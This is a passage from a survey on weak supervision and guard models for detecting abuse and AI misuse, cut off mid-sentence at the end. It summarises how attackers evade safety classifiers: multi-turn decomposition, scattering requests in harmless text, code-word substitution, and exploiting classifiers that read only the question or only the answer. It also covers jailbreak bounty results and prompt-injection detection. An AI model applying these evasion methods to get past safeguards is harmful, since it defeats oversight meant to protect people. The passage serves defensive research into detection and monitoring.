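The correction raised F1 and narrowed both gaps on HateXplain. On CivilComments, it narrowed the gaps mainly because the classifier flagged almost nothing. The F1 of 0.047 implies that it caught only about 3% of the toxic comments. Shin and colleagues suspect this happened because so few of the comments were toxic. If so, the correction may also work poorly for even rarer harms.

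### Merging raters' votes at Twitter

The largest test of label models on harmful content used human raters instead of rules. In *Can we get smarter than majority vote?*, Shin and Schoenauer Sebag (2022) studied "marginally abusive" tweets, which a platform might choose not to recommend to people who don't follow the author. Raters had labelled about 380,000 tweets, typically five times each, for a total of about 1.9 million labels.

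The researchers merged the labels in four ways, trained the same type of classifier on each merged set, and tested the classifiers on other tweets, 2.5% of which were marginally abusive. The FlyingSquid software implements the triplet method.

| Merging method | PR AUC | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.685 | 0.983 |
| Snorkel | 0.675 | 0.980 |
| FlyingSquid | 0.660 | 0.979 |
| Dawid and Skene | 0.686 | 0.979 |

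The difference between majority vote and Dawid and Skene's method was not statistically significant, while Snorkel and FlyingSquid did significantly worse. Classifiers that predicted each rater's label separately, as Davani and colleagues proposed, did not significantly improve on majority vote either.

Shin and Schoenauer Sebag suggest that weighting didn't help because errors in estimating the raters' accuracies did more harm than the weights did good. The benefit may have been small even with accurate estimates. Suppose that five raters are each between 88% and 92% accurate. A 92% rater has a weight of 2.44 and an 88% rater has a weight of 1.99, so two of the best raters can't outvote three of the worst. If both labels were equally likely beforehand, the weighted vote would always match the majority.

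The set-up also favoured majority vote. The researchers decided the correct label for each test tweet by majority vote, so a label model that correctly overruled a mistaken majority would have been marked wrong. They had also removed raters with fewer than 2,000 labels, whose estimated accuracy tended to be lower and whose votes a label model could usefully have discounted. They had so much data that training on 80% of it gave similar results, and better labels might matter more to a team with fewer examples.

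With every merging method, PR AUC rose when the classifier trained on probabilities instead of labels rounded to "abusive" or "not abusive". The gain was less than 0.5% for majority vote and 2.5% for Snorkel. For majority vote, the probability was the share of raters who considered the tweet abusive.

### Majority vote with real rules

Rules often differ in accuracy more than trained raters do, so weights should matter more for rules. Simulations in *WRENCH* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) gave some support for this. The choice of label model mattered more when the rules' accuracies varied widely or the rules often abstained.

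WRENCH is a collection of 22 datasets, each with its own labelling rules, and has become a standard test of weak supervision. No combination of label model and end classifier was consistently the best on its 14 classification tasks. Majority vote and MeTaL, a later label model from Snorkel's developers, did best on average. These results support weighting less strongly than the earlier tests by Ratner and colleagues did.

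Majority vote may be a worse choice when the pooled rules are related. When the WRENCH researchers generated correlated rules, or rules that worked better on some parts of the data than on others, newer label models had a clear advantage. Those rules came from single words and short phrases in two datasets, so they may not behave like rules copied between organisations.

None of WRENCH's datasets covers abuse or extremism. The closest are two on spam, and on both, classifiers trained with rules matched those trained on gold labels. According to *ULF* (2022), one rule for YouTube comments votes "spam" if a comment contains the word "my", and another votes "not spam" if it has fewer than five words. Yet the best classifier trained on a majority vote of such simple rules was 98.0% accurate, compared with 97.5% for the best one trained on gold labels. On text messages, the best F1 scores were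 98.0 with rules and 97.0 with gold labels.

A majority vote of the rules made many mistakes on YouTube spam in An and Dasgupta's tests, so the final classifier probably corrected many of them. The classifier was a language model that had learned a lot about English before it was trained on the rules' labels.

The spam scores probably overstate performance a little. The YouTube test set has only 250 comments, so the difference between 98.0% and 97.5% is about one comment. The scores are also the best from dozens of combinations, which favours the approach with more combinations. Spam is much more common in the YouTube dataset than serious harm is on most platforms.

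Rule-trained classifiers did much worse on some of WRENCH's other tasks. The best one for chemical relationships was 61.6% accurate, compared with 89.8% for a classifier trained on gold labels.

### How many gold labels are rules worth?

Researchers often use a separate set of gold labels to choose a classifier's settings and decide when to stop training, even when the training set contains none. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) argue that a team with those labels would usually get better results by training on them.

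Classifiers trained on merged rule labels were tested on eight WRENCH datasets, including film reviews and news articles. Without gold labels to choose the settings, they did no better than the merged labels themselves. A few gold labels per class improved them, but classifiers trained directly on the gold labels overtook them, usually at 10 to 20 gold labels per class on the classification tasks. That is roughly 20 to 100 labels for a task with two to five classes, and people often summarise the finding as "about 50".

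Rules still helped when there were fewer than five gold labels per class. Zhu and colleagues also trained a classifier on the merged labels first and then on the gold labels. With 50 gold labels per class, this improved on training with gold labels alone by less than 1% on six of the eight datasets.

Gold labels were often most useful when they contradicted the rules. Performance was best when about half of the gold labels agreed with the merged labels, and dropped substantially when more than 70% did. This suggests that teams pooling their rules should have reviewers spend some of their time on messages that the rules are likely to have mislabelled.

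In *Stronger Than You Think*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) reply that the older datasets were too easy. They created BoxWRENCH, a set of tasks that have more classes, have less balanced classes or require specialist knowledge, and they took more care over the labelling rules.

Their main measure is the crossover point, the number of gold labels at which a classifier trained only on those labels scores as well as one that also uses the rules. Beyond that point, the rules no longer help. The crossover point was below 200 gold labels on four of six older datasets, which broadly confirms Zhu and colleagues' finding. It was above 1,000 for sorting banking questions into 77 categories and for sorting product reviews into 31.

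A crossover point can make the rules look more useful than they are, because accuracy with and without them may be close long before the lines cross. On a task with requests to a voice assistant, the rules raised accuracy from 75.3% to 81.1% with 127 gold labels, but only from 85.5% to 86.3% with 508. The lines crossed at around 1,000 labels. Gold labels alone reached 82.0% with 254 examples, so adding the rules to the first 127 labels helped only about as much as adding 130 more labels.

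Better rules can move the crossover point. The researchers rewrote the rules for chemical relationships with advice from a neuroscience student, and the crossover point moved from about 800 gold labels to 1,600. But with 803 gold labels, the new rules raised the score only from 0.773 to 0.778.

Rules can also be reused in other languages. BoxWRENCH translated Chinese and Japanese voice requests into English, applied the English rules, and trained a classifier on the original text with the resulting labels. The crossover points were above 1,000 labelled examples. This could help a pool whose contributors mostly write rules in English, although coded insults may be harder to translate accurately than requests to play music.

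### Where harm detection fits in

The BoxWRENCH task most like detecting a rare harm is finding unfair terms in online contracts. It has eight types of unfair term, but more than 90% of the sentences belong to a single class, presumably the one for fair terms. A law student wrote the rules after looking at 24 labelled examples. The table shows macro-F1 for classifiers trained on gold labels alone and for classifiers trained first on the rules' merged labels.

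| Gold labels | Gold labels alone | Rules merged by majority vote, then gold labels | Rules merged by triplet method, then gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.109 | 0.153 | 0.109 |
| 50 | 0.165 | 0.345 | 0.170 |
| 100 | 0.253 | 0.483 | 0.232 |
| 200 | 0.347 | 0.582 | 0.352 |

With a majority vote, the rules and 50 gold labels did as well as 200 gold labels alone, and using gold labels alone hadn't overtaken using both by the end of the test. This is probably because 200 randomly chosen sentences contain fewer than 20 unfair ones, spread over eight types, whereas a lawyer can write a rule for an unfair term without first finding many examples of it.

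The triplet method added almost nothing here, although Fu and colleagues found that it did much better than majority vote when positive examples were rare. The best label model for rare classes therefore seems to depend on the rules and the task.

Serious harm is rarer than unfair contract terms. At a base rate of 0.05%, finding ten harmful messages would mean labelling about 20,000 random ones, so getting ten labels per class would take much more work than it did for film reviews.

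Class balance made a large difference on the Wikipedia comments, even though the subject stayed the same. When half the comments were attacks, simple word-based classifiers reached a macro-F1 of about 0.8 with around 150 gold labels. When attacks made up their natural 12% of the comments, one of those classifiers stayed below 0.5 even with 1,024 gold labels. A classifier that never flagged anything would have scored 0.47 on that natural mix.

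However, ready-made language models performed much better on the natural mix, and with gold labels they outperformed the rules. Obvious insults may therefore be closer to the easy tasks, because a language model's training data already contains plenty of them. Rare harms that take expertise to recognise, such as suspicious questions about pathogens, are probably closer to the contract task. This is inferred from a few datasets, since nobody seems to have measured a crossover point for such a harm.

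The crossover tests draw their gold labels at random, but a safety team could use its rules to find likely examples and then have people label those, as Redwood did with injuries in fiction. Reviewers would find more harmful examples for the same amount of reading, so a classifier trained on gold labels might match the rule-trained one with fewer labels. However, reviewers would rarely see the kinds of harm that no rule matches.

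Newer language models could also change the answer. Zhu and colleagues and the BoxWRENCH researchers tested BERT, RoBERTa and similar models, which are small and old by current standards. A better model would probably need fewer gold labels to learn a task, which would make rules less valuable. But Zhu and colleagues found that models with more prior training were better at ignoring the rules' mistakes, which would make rules more valuable. Neither study shows which effect is larger.

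## Rules, language models and guard models for detecting AI misuse

The harm in a request to an AI model often depends on what the person plans to do with the answer, whereas an abusive post usually contains the harm itself. A match on a keyword rule is therefore weaker evidence of AI misuse than of spam or insults, and developers of guard models mostly get their labels in other ways.

### Why misuse is hard to describe in rules

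A person can spread a harmful request across a conversation. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of systems that screen AI conversations, describes attacks that break a request into less harmful questions, or that begin innocently and move towards the goal in small steps. A rule applied to one message at a time may match none of the messages. A rule could be applied to the whole conversation, but its author would have to guess in advance which combinations of questions are suspicious.

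Harmful and legitimate requests also use many of the same words. A nurse and a person planning an overdose may ask about the same dose of the same drug. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a filter that blocks a medical article on suicide prevention because the article contains the term "self-harm".

People who know that a filter exists can disguise their wording too. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who scattered a request through harmless-looking text, or got the model to replace the names of chemicals with innocent words. These disguises can make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one such attack and to 49% under another. The gap between the two scores suggests that attackers could find disguises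 that harm the answers less.

In *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models*, Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues (2024) found that a list of harmful words contributed little. They were training a reward model, which scores AI answers so that another model can learn to give better ones. In their main dataset, people had chosen the more helpful and less harmful answer from each pair. One labelling rule counted the harmful words in both answers and voted for the one with fewer.

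The rule voted on 4.42% of the pairs and matched the human choice on 57.75% of those, compared with 50% for guessing. That is about 34 extra matches for every 10,000 pairs in the dataset. The result measures harm detection only indirectly, because people were also judging helpfulness, so a rule could correctly pick the less harmful answer and still differ from their choice.

In two versions of a dataset rated by GPT-4, the preferred answers contained more harmful words than the rejected ones (235 vs. 200 and 317 vs. 238). Perhaps the preferred answers dealt with sensitive subjects in more detail. Hauptvogel and colleagues didn't trust this pattern to hold elsewhere, so they left the keyword rules out for those datasets.

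### Where guard models get their labels

Many guard models combine human labels with labels from language models. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports that Meta trained Llama Guard 4 on data from earlier Llama Guard models, including human preference data, and added images and text in several languages. NVIDIA trained its Nemotron guard model on a partly synthetic set of prompts and answers.

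In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) combine the two kinds of label. They took "safe" and "unsafe" labels from WildGuardTrain, a public dataset that they describe as human-annotated. The dataset has no labels for the type of harm, so they used GPT-4.1 to sort the unsafe examples into 14 types of harm and 11 types of attack. They automatically assigned the safe examples to the category "benign".

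The resulting model has 0.3 billion parameters, while the models it was compared with have 7 to 27 billion. Its average F1 on five tests of users' prompts was 87.7, against 89.4 for the best of the larger models. On four tests of AI answers, it averaged 82.7, against 84.1. It processed a short text in 26 milliseconds, while an 8-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard took 426.

Zaratiana and colleagues also measured what GPT-4.1's labels added. Flagging a prompt when either GLiGuard's main judgement or its predicted category indicated harm raised average F1 from 87.0 to 87.7. The score rose by 4.3 points on a set of plainly harmful prompts but fell by 4.0 on OpenAI's moderation data, which contains more borderline material. Using the predicted attack types too lowered the average to 87.3.

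GLiGuard still makes some of the same mistakes as a keyword rule. It classified "If I don't burn it down, I'm set back years financially" as a crime, and it missed harmful requests inside long fictional stories. Some of its apparent errors were on fragments such as "Yes, that is the one", which annotators had labelled unsafe after reading the rest of the conversation.

Mendu and colleagues got all of their training labels from a language model. They wanted to remove harmful web pages from AI training text, so they wrote a long prompt instructing GPT-4o to separate pages that promote harm from pages that merely discuss it. Two experts labelled 491 pages to test the prompt, which had precision of 0.87, recall of 0.79 and F1 of 0.83. GPT-4o then labelled 3 million pages, and the researchers trained a much smaller model, HarmFormer, on about 250,000 of them.

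HarmFormer's F1 of 0.85 measures agreement with GPT-4o, not with the experts. The prompt often mislabelled news reports that quoted hateful statements, and HarmFormer learned to make the same mistake. A test set labelled with the same prompt can't reveal such errors, because it counts them as correct answers.

The prompt also worked badly with other models. Its F1 fell to 0.64 with Gemini 2 Flash and 0.35 with Gemma 2 27B. A team that contributes a prompt to a pool should therefore record the exact model it tested the prompt on.

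### Training on text written to fit a policy

Another way to get labelled examples is to choose the label first and then write text to match. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, used this approach at Anthropic to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their written policy, or constitution, lists harmful and harmless categories. For example, "acquiring restricted chemicals" is harmful, while explaining high-school chemistry is harmless. Close pairs like these teach the classifier that mentioning a chemical isn't enough to make a text harmful.

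A language model without safety training writes questions for each category and answers them. Another prompt removes accidental refusals. The researchers then translate and paraphrase the texts, add known styles of attack, and have a model invent new attacks. They also mix in ordinary harmless text to reduce false alarms. This gives them as many harmful examples as they want, however rare the harm is in real conversations, and they can generate a new set when the policy changes.

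Anthropic first tested an early version by offering 405 people up to $15,000 to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on nearly every question in a subject. The participants spent an estimated 3,000-plus hours trying, and nobody got answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. However, this version refused many harmless requests.

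A later version was more practical. In automated tests, the model refused over 95% of attacks kept out of training, compared with 14% without classifiers. Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the cost of running the model rose by 23.7%. The 3,000 hours of human testing were on the early version, so the evidence that the later one is robust is weaker.

Cunningham and colleagues later found that attackers could get past the original design because one classifier read only the question and another read only the answer. They replaced both with a single classifier that reads the answer together with the question. Testers found two serious weaknesses in the new design in 226,000 attempts, and 13 in the original in 695,000. The new design's rate was roughly half the original's, although two cases are too few to measure it precisely.

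Reading the whole exchange took 50% more compute, so the researchers added a lighter first check. In one version, this check passed about 10% of traffic to the classifier that reads the whole exchange. In the final system, the first check reads the AI model's internal activity, which the model has already computed to write its answer. That system used one-fortieth as much compute as the single classifier and flagged 0.05% of real traffic.

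In 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found an attack that made the final system answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. Paid testers had also found no such attack on an intermediate version, but experts outside the paid programme broke it with much effort and automated tools.

Synthetic text can mislead a classifier in ways that real text doesn't. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) found that a small Mistral model detected 97% of the harmful requests in their first test, far more than any other system. Another Mistral model had written some of those requests. After the researchers paraphrased them, the small model's score fell to 94%, and no other system's score changed much. The researchers think the small model had recognised the other Mistral model's writing style. A classifier trained on one model's text could similarly learn to detect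 that model's style as well as harmful content.

### Models that read the policy at run time

Like CoPE, gpt-oss-safeguard takes a written policy as input along with each message. OpenAI built it by further training its open-weight reasoning model on an internal policy-labelling task, according to *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*.

Guard models differ in how much of a custom policy they can accept. *CompanionSafe* (2026), which tests safeguards for AI companions, gives gpt-oss-safeguard and several general language models the same written policy. Llama Guard 3 accepts a custom list of categories, so the researchers could enter their own 13. Qwen3Guard uses a fixed policy template, so its votes in a pool would follow Alibaba's definition of harm regardless of the pool's policy.

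A model that can read a policy may not follow it. The subtitle of *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* refers to the "rigid priors" of AI evaluators, meaning fixed assumptions about harm that they bring to the task. Longer policies don't solve this problem for weaker models. Berlin and Swanda found that GPT-5.4 Nano did not apply written exclusions.

### Guard models against general language models

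Results from the BELLS benchmark suggested that specialised guard models were hardly worth using. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) collected 990 direct questions in 11 categories, some harmless, some borderline and some harmful, and made more than 5,000 disguised versions. They tested specialised products and six general language models on these, simply asking the general models whether each question was harmful.

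Averaged over the 11 categories, the general models detected between 75% and 86% of the direct harmful questions. Lakera Guard detected 67%, Llama Guard 4 63%, LangKit 23%, Prompt Guard 5% and LLM Guard under 1%. NVIDIA's NeMo matched the best general models at 86%, but it worked by giving GPT-3.5 a detailed prompt, and it wrongly flagged 19% of harmless questions.

The specialised products recognised some well-known attacks but often failed when an attacker encoded the text in an unfamiliar way. Mariaccia and colleagues concluded that the products had learned the surface patterns of attacks rather than what makes a request harmful.

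The comparison was partly unfair. Prompt Guard, for instance, is an attack detector, and its developers may never have intended it to catch direct harmful questions. A platform that relied on it alone would still have had a serious gap.

Among the general models, Claude 3.7 answered up to 30% of the questions that it classified as harmful when asked to judge them, and Mistral Large answered more than half. A separate check, in which the same model classifies each question before replying, could have prevented many of those answers.

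BELLS-O, the successor to BELLS, gives a more favourable picture of guard models. Waibl and colleagues tested 33 systems from 17 developers and measured false alarms, speed and cost as well as detection. They tested each specialised system only on the main task it was built for. For direct requests, they used 100 examples of each of 11 types of harm and 300 harmless examples, and left out borderline cases. The table shows some of the leading systems for each task.

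| Task | System | Type | Harmful examples detected | Harmless examples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | Qwen3Guard 8B | guard model | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| Direct requests | gpt-oss-120b | general model | 93.5% | 0.3% |
| AI answers | Qwen3Guard 8B | guard model | 95.8% | 0.0% |
| AI answers | GPT-5.2 | general model | 95.4% | 0.0% |
| Disguised requests | Lakera Guard | attack detector | 95.3% | 81.9% |
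| Disguised requests | GPT-5.2 | general model | 90.5% | 15.9% |
| Prompt injection | PIGuard | attack detector | 92.1% | 0.3% |

On direct requests and AI answers, the best guard models were as accurate as the best general models and much faster. Qwen3Guard checked an answer in 0.13 seconds and cost about 9 cents per 1,000 answers, or 1 cent if it processed many at once. GPT-5.2 took 1.12 seconds and cost 95 cents per 1,000.

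Guard models have probably improved since BELLS, but the tests also differ. Removing the borderline cases made the task easier for every system, and testing each product for its intended purpose helped the specialised ones. With only 300 harmless examples, BELLS-O can't measure a false alarm rate as low as Anthropic's 0.05% target.

General models kept their advantage on disguised requests. Every dedicated attack detector flagged more than a quarter of the harmless requests that looked like attacks. BELLS-O counts a harmless question worded like an attack as harmless. A platform might prefer to flag it, since the person may be testing its defences, and Lakera Guard's record would look better by that standard.

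The result reversed again for prompt injection, where no general model detected more than 69.2%. However, the researchers had asked those models to look for harm, and a planted instruction such as "forward this email" may not sound harmful. A more specific question might have closed some of the gap.

Within a model family, newer or larger models mostly raised fewer false alarms but didn't catch more attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 14.4% of the harmless examples in the disguised-request tests, down from 25.6% for Sonnet 4.5, while its detection rate barely changed (77.7% compared with 76.6%). GPT-5.4 detected slightly fewer attacks than GPT-5.2. A more capable model therefore doesn't necessarily miss fewer attacks, although later models could break this pattern.

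### Do language models make pooled rules obsolete?

The case for replacing pooled rules with a general language model is strong. The model can recognise a harmful request even when it is worded in a way that no rule's author thought of. A single team can write the policy, which removes most of the problems with conflicting definitions, copied rules and saboteurs. Changing the policy means editing a document instead of asking ten teams to revise their code.

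Cost is the most obvious objection. At BELLS-O's prices, a service that produced 100 million answers a day would pay about $95,000 a day to check them all with GPT-5.2, or about $1,100 with Qwen3Guard running in large batches. Simpler classifiers cost even less. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a classifier based on word frequencies costs $0.17 per million requests. On attacks from the same sources as its training data, its F1 was 0.964, close to the 0.974 of a fine-tuned language model that cost 80 times more.

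But classifiers that use little compute can fail badly on unfamiliar attacks. When Majhi and colleagues tested a similar classifier on attacks from five new sources, it labelled 72% of them harmless with high confidence. Their pipeline sent only uncertain cases to a stronger model, so those attacks never reached it.

The cost objection also applies only to live use. In data programming, a language model needs to label the training examples only once, and a small end classifier then handles live traffic. Labelling a million answers with GPT-5.2 would cost about $950. A team that wants a cheap detector can therefore train one on a language model's labels, as Mendu and colleagues did, without writing any rules.

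Shared blind spots are a more serious objection. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, tested language models as labellers on 1.25 million comments from news sites. Several human raters had already voted on each comment, and the researchers counted it as toxic if at least half of them did. By that standard, 7.6% were toxic, but Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 22.3%. Its kappa with the human labels was 0.25, compared with 0.43 between a randomly chosen rater and the majority of the others.

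At those rates, only about 22% of the comments that Haiku flagged were toxic according to the raters. Much of the disagreement came from the word "you". Haiku flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments that didn't contain the word or a variant of it, and 51% of those that contained four or more instances. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%. Showing Haiku the comment each reply was answering lowered its agreement with the raters, to a kappa of 0.18 on replies.

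Some of the excess comes from Haiku's threshold for flagging a comment. When Yue and Vance asked it for a score from 0 to 100 and flagged only as many comments as the raters had, kappa rose to 0.31 on a 5% sample. Detoxify, a small open-source classifier, had a kappa of 0.50 when it flagged the same share of the full set.

All seven language models in the study flagged text containing "you" too often, so a label model that assumed their errors were independent would overestimate their accuracy. This shared error may matter less for detecting AI misuse, because Yue and Vance didn't find it in conversations between people and chatbots. The models could still share other blind spots there.

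BELLS contains a possible example. Each of the six general models detected at most 30% of the harmful requests for expert advice, while Llama Guard 4 detected 47% and Lakera Guard 43%. Using several of the general models together would not have helped much, even though they came from six companies. They may have classified such requests as acceptable, a difference in policy that a clear written definition could fix.

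Unfamiliar material is another weak point. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) cites an audit that compared AI safety judges with 6,642 human-verified labels. The judges were substantially less accurate when the material was both ambiguous and unfamiliar in several ways.

The best argument for rules is that they can use information that isn't in the conversation. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write a polite message from a bank's security team. The text alone may not show whether the user works for the bank, but a rule could check whether the account is one day old and shares a payment card with ten banned accounts.

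A company could also use that information by including the account's history in a language model's prompt. But it might not want to send payment data to an outside model, and it could hardly share the data with other companies in a pool. With a rule, the company can run the check internally and share only the resulting vote. A rule also gives the same answer for the same input, which makes mistakes easier to trace.

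The evidence that account history helps is indirect. In Google's content tasks, rules based on slow or private signals greatly improved the trained classifier, but those tasks had no stated connection to AI misuse. The text also has to contain some sign of the harm for the classifier to detect. If an honest bank employee and a scammer send identical requests, better training labels won't help the classifier tell them apart, so the live system would need the account data too.

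A keyword list therefore adds little except speed when a general language model can already recognise the harm. Rules remain worth pooling when they draw on private records or on expertise that the models lack, or when they correct a known weakness in the models.

### Using prompts as labelling rules

A team can combine labelling rules with language models by using prompts as rules. The team asks a language model several narrow questions about a conversation, rather than whether it is harmful, and decides in advance what each answer means. A "yes" might count as a "harmful" vote and a "no" as an abstention. A label model then merges these votes with those of ordinary rules.

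In an invented example, a platform wants to detect fraud with four rules. Three are questions for a language model, and the fourth checks account records.

| Rule | Assumed accuracy | Vote on one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Does the user want a message that appears to come from a company? | 80% | harmful |
| Does the user ask how to avoid spam filters? | 80% | abstains |
| Does the user say that the message is for staff training? | 75% | safe |
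| Does the account share a payment card with a banned account? | 85% | harmful |

If fraud and honest use are equally likely beforehand and the rules' errors are independent, the three prompts give a 57% probability of fraud. Adding the account rule raises it to 88%. In practice, fraud is much rarer, so both figures would be lower.

Narrow questions make the result easier to correct. If scammers learn to mention staff training, the third rule will become less accurate, and an engineer can remove it without rewriting the policy. Experts who can't program can also contribute questions.

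However, the independence assumption is doubtful. One model answers all three questions from the same text, so misinterpreting the text once could affect every answer. Using a different model for each question may not help much, since models from different companies also share errors. The account rule's errors are more likely to be independent because it uses different data.

Recent safety research often combines AI judges, but usually by simple voting. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) labels an answer "unsafe" if at least two of three guard models flag it. But the guard models cover different harms. For example, WildGuard's categories include privacy, while the four that the researchers used for ShieldGemma don't. ShieldGemma's "safe" vote on a privacy violation should therefore count as an abstention, but a two-out-of-three vote treats it as evidence of safety.

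Voting can still be better than trusting one judge. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) tests a way to restore safe behaviour in models that have lost it through further training. Three language models judged whether each answer refused or complied with a harmful request, and the majority decided. For some of the smaller models, a change that improved safety according to the majority appeared to reduce it when only one judge was used, or vice versa.

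Requiring unanimity has worked less well. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026), three small language models marked the unsafe words in prompts, and a word counted as unsafe only if all three marked it. A guard model trained on these labels was much worse at identifying unsafe words than one trained on labels from the paper's own method.

*SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) comes closer to a label model. It found that three guard models often disagreed about requests and answers involving images. It ran all three on an existing labelled set and measured how often the content was unsafe for each combination of verdicts. It then grouped combinations with similar rates into five levels of risk, instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict.

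This method measures how reliable each combination of verdicts is, so it accounts for shared errors automatically. But it needs gold labels for every combination. One of the guard models gives three possible verdicts and the others give two, so there are only 12 combinations. Twenty rules with two possible votes each would have more than a million. A label model avoids this problem by estimating one or two numbers per rule, but it has to assume much more about how the rules' errors are related.

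No published study seems to have combined answers to prompted safety questions with a label model that uses no gold labels, then tested the resulting guard model. On Kohli's panel of nine language models, Dawid and Skene's method did slightly worse than a majority vote, which gives some reason to doubt the approach. A fair test would train the same small classifier on one language model's labels, on a majority vote of several prompts and on a label model's probabilities. It would then repeat all three with account rules added, using conversations labelled by people who could see the account's later behaviour.

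## Checking a detector when harm is rare

Comparing detectors fairly requires gold labels, because the rules' votes can't show how much harm a detector misses. If every rule in a pool votes "safe" on 500 messages containing a new code word, the votes are the same whether the messages are drug deals or recipes, so no calculation based only on the votes can distinguish the two cases.

Agreement between rules is more informative when some gold labels are available. Álvarez and colleagues prove that the error rates of two rules can't differ by more than the share of examples on which the rules disagree. Two rules that disagree on 2% of messages could both be wrong 1% of the time, or both 40% of the time. But if gold labels show that one of them is wrong on 3% of messages, the other must be wrong on between 1% and 5%.

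### One million messages

If 0.1% of the messages on a platform are harmful, a million messages include 1,000 harmful ones. A detector with 90% recall catches 900 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,000 safe messages, it produces 9,990 false positives. Only 900 of the 10,890 flagged messages are harmful, so precision is about 8%.

Perfect recall would raise precision only to 9%. Reducing false alarms has a much larger effect.

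| Safe messages wrongly flagged | False alarms | Precision at 90% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90% |

A small test can't distinguish between the false-alarm rates in these rows. In Waibl and colleagues' tests, Qwen3Guard flagged none of 300 harmless examples, but a detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless examples would have about a 5% chance of doing the same. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.01%, a team would need to test about 30,000 harmless examples and get no false alarms.

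Once a detector is running, its precision is fairly easy to measure, because reviewers only have to read a random sample of the messages it flags. If 8% of a sample of 400 are harmful, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points.

### How many labels it takes to measure recall

Recall takes more work to measure because reviewers must also look for the 100 harmful messages that the detector missed among the 989,110 it didn't flag. They would need to label about 100,000 randomly sampled messages to find 100 harmful ones, which would take more than 800 hours at 30 seconds per message. If the detector caught 90 of those 100, the 95% confidence interval for its recall would still be about 83% to 94%.

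Teams can collect harmful messages more easily from past investigations. If a detector misses none of 300 known harmful messages, its miss rate is probably below 1%. A detector with a miss rate of m catches all 300 with probability (1 − m)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when m is 1% and lower when m is larger. As a rule of thumb, if a detector misses none of n harmful messages, its miss rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. One miss in 300 raises this limit to about 1.6%.

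The limit applies only to harmful messages like those in the test. If the 300 messages cover ten types of harm equally, each type has 30, and catching all 30 shows only that the miss rate for that type is below about 10%. The calculation also assumes the messages are independent, so thirty paraphrases of each of ten scams provide much less evidence than 300 different scams.

### Harm that no rule matches

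When a team uses its rules to find test examples, the resulting test never includes harm that the rules don't cover.

Suppose the rules vote on 600 of the 1,000 harmful messages. The end classifier catches 570 of these, but only 80 of the other 400. A test made up only of messages the rules vote on would put recall at 95%, when it is 65% across all harmful messages. Adding more test messages of the same kind would narrow the confidence interval around 95% without correcting the error.

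The classifier is likely to be weakest on harmful messages that no rule matches. *WeShap* (Guan and Koudas, 2024) follows the usual practice of dropping examples with no votes before training the end classifier. These messages are then missing from both the training data and the test. For its injury classifier, Redwood avoided the gap in testing by drawing a later test set without selecting for injury.

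The most direct remedy is to label a random sample of the messages on which no rule voted. If the rules vote on 20,000 of the million messages, the other 980,000 contain the 400 uncovered harmful ones. A sample of 10,000 would include about four of them, which is too few to measure recall well but enough to show that the rules miss some harmful messages and perhaps to suggest a new rule. Finding none would not prove that the rules miss only a few, because the 980,000 could still contain about 290 harmful messages.

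#### Sampling some messages more heavily

Stratified sampling makes better use of the reviewers' time. The team divides messages into groups, labels a larger share of the messages in groups where it expects more harm, and then corrects for the uneven sampling. If reviewers label one in five messages from a group, each harmful message they find there counts as five.

The table applies this to the detector with 90% recall. "Near misses" are unflagged messages that scored just below the threshold or matched a rule.

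| Group | Messages | Labelled | Harmful messages found | Each one counts as | Estimated harmful messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,890 | 2,178 | 180 | 5 | 900 |
| Near misses | 50,000 | 2,500 | 4 | 20 | 80 |
| Everything else | 939,110 | 5,000 | 0 | 188 | 0 |

The detector flagged 180 of the 184 harmful messages the reviewers found, so its recall would appear to be 98% without the correction. The corrected estimate is 900/980, or 92%, which is close to the true 90%. This estimate takes fewer than 10,000 labels, and a random sample of the same size would contain only about ten harmful messages.

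A single message can still change the estimate substantially. In this example, the largest group contains 20 harmful messages, so the reviewers have about a 10% chance of finding at least one. Finding one would add 188 to the estimated total of harmful messages and lower estimated recall to 77%. A team should therefore publish a confidence interval with the estimate, and should never leave the largest group out of the sample because it looks safe.

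#### Testing with deliberate attacks

A red-team set consists of harmful messages that people wrote to get past a detector. It can expose weaknesses that are too rare to appear in a random sample of practical size, or that nobody has exploited yet. But the writers choose what to include, so a detector that misses 30% of their messages doesn't necessarily miss 30% of real harm. Correcting for uneven sampling doesn't help, because the messages didn't come from real traffic. Red-team results are most useful as a list of failures to fix, kept separate from the estimate of recall.

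### Aggregation that assumes the worst case

Gold labels can also make the merged training labels more reliable. Most label models need assumptions about how the rules' errors are related. Worst-case methods instead use limits on how often each rule is wrong, which can come from gold labels. Many possible sets of true labels may fit those limits, and these methods produce the predictions with the smallest worst-case error across all of them.

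Arachie and Huang (2018), in *Adversarial Label Learning*, train a classifier in this way. Their program repeatedly adjusts the classifier to reduce its error, and adjusts the labels, within the limits, to increase it. In short, it solves

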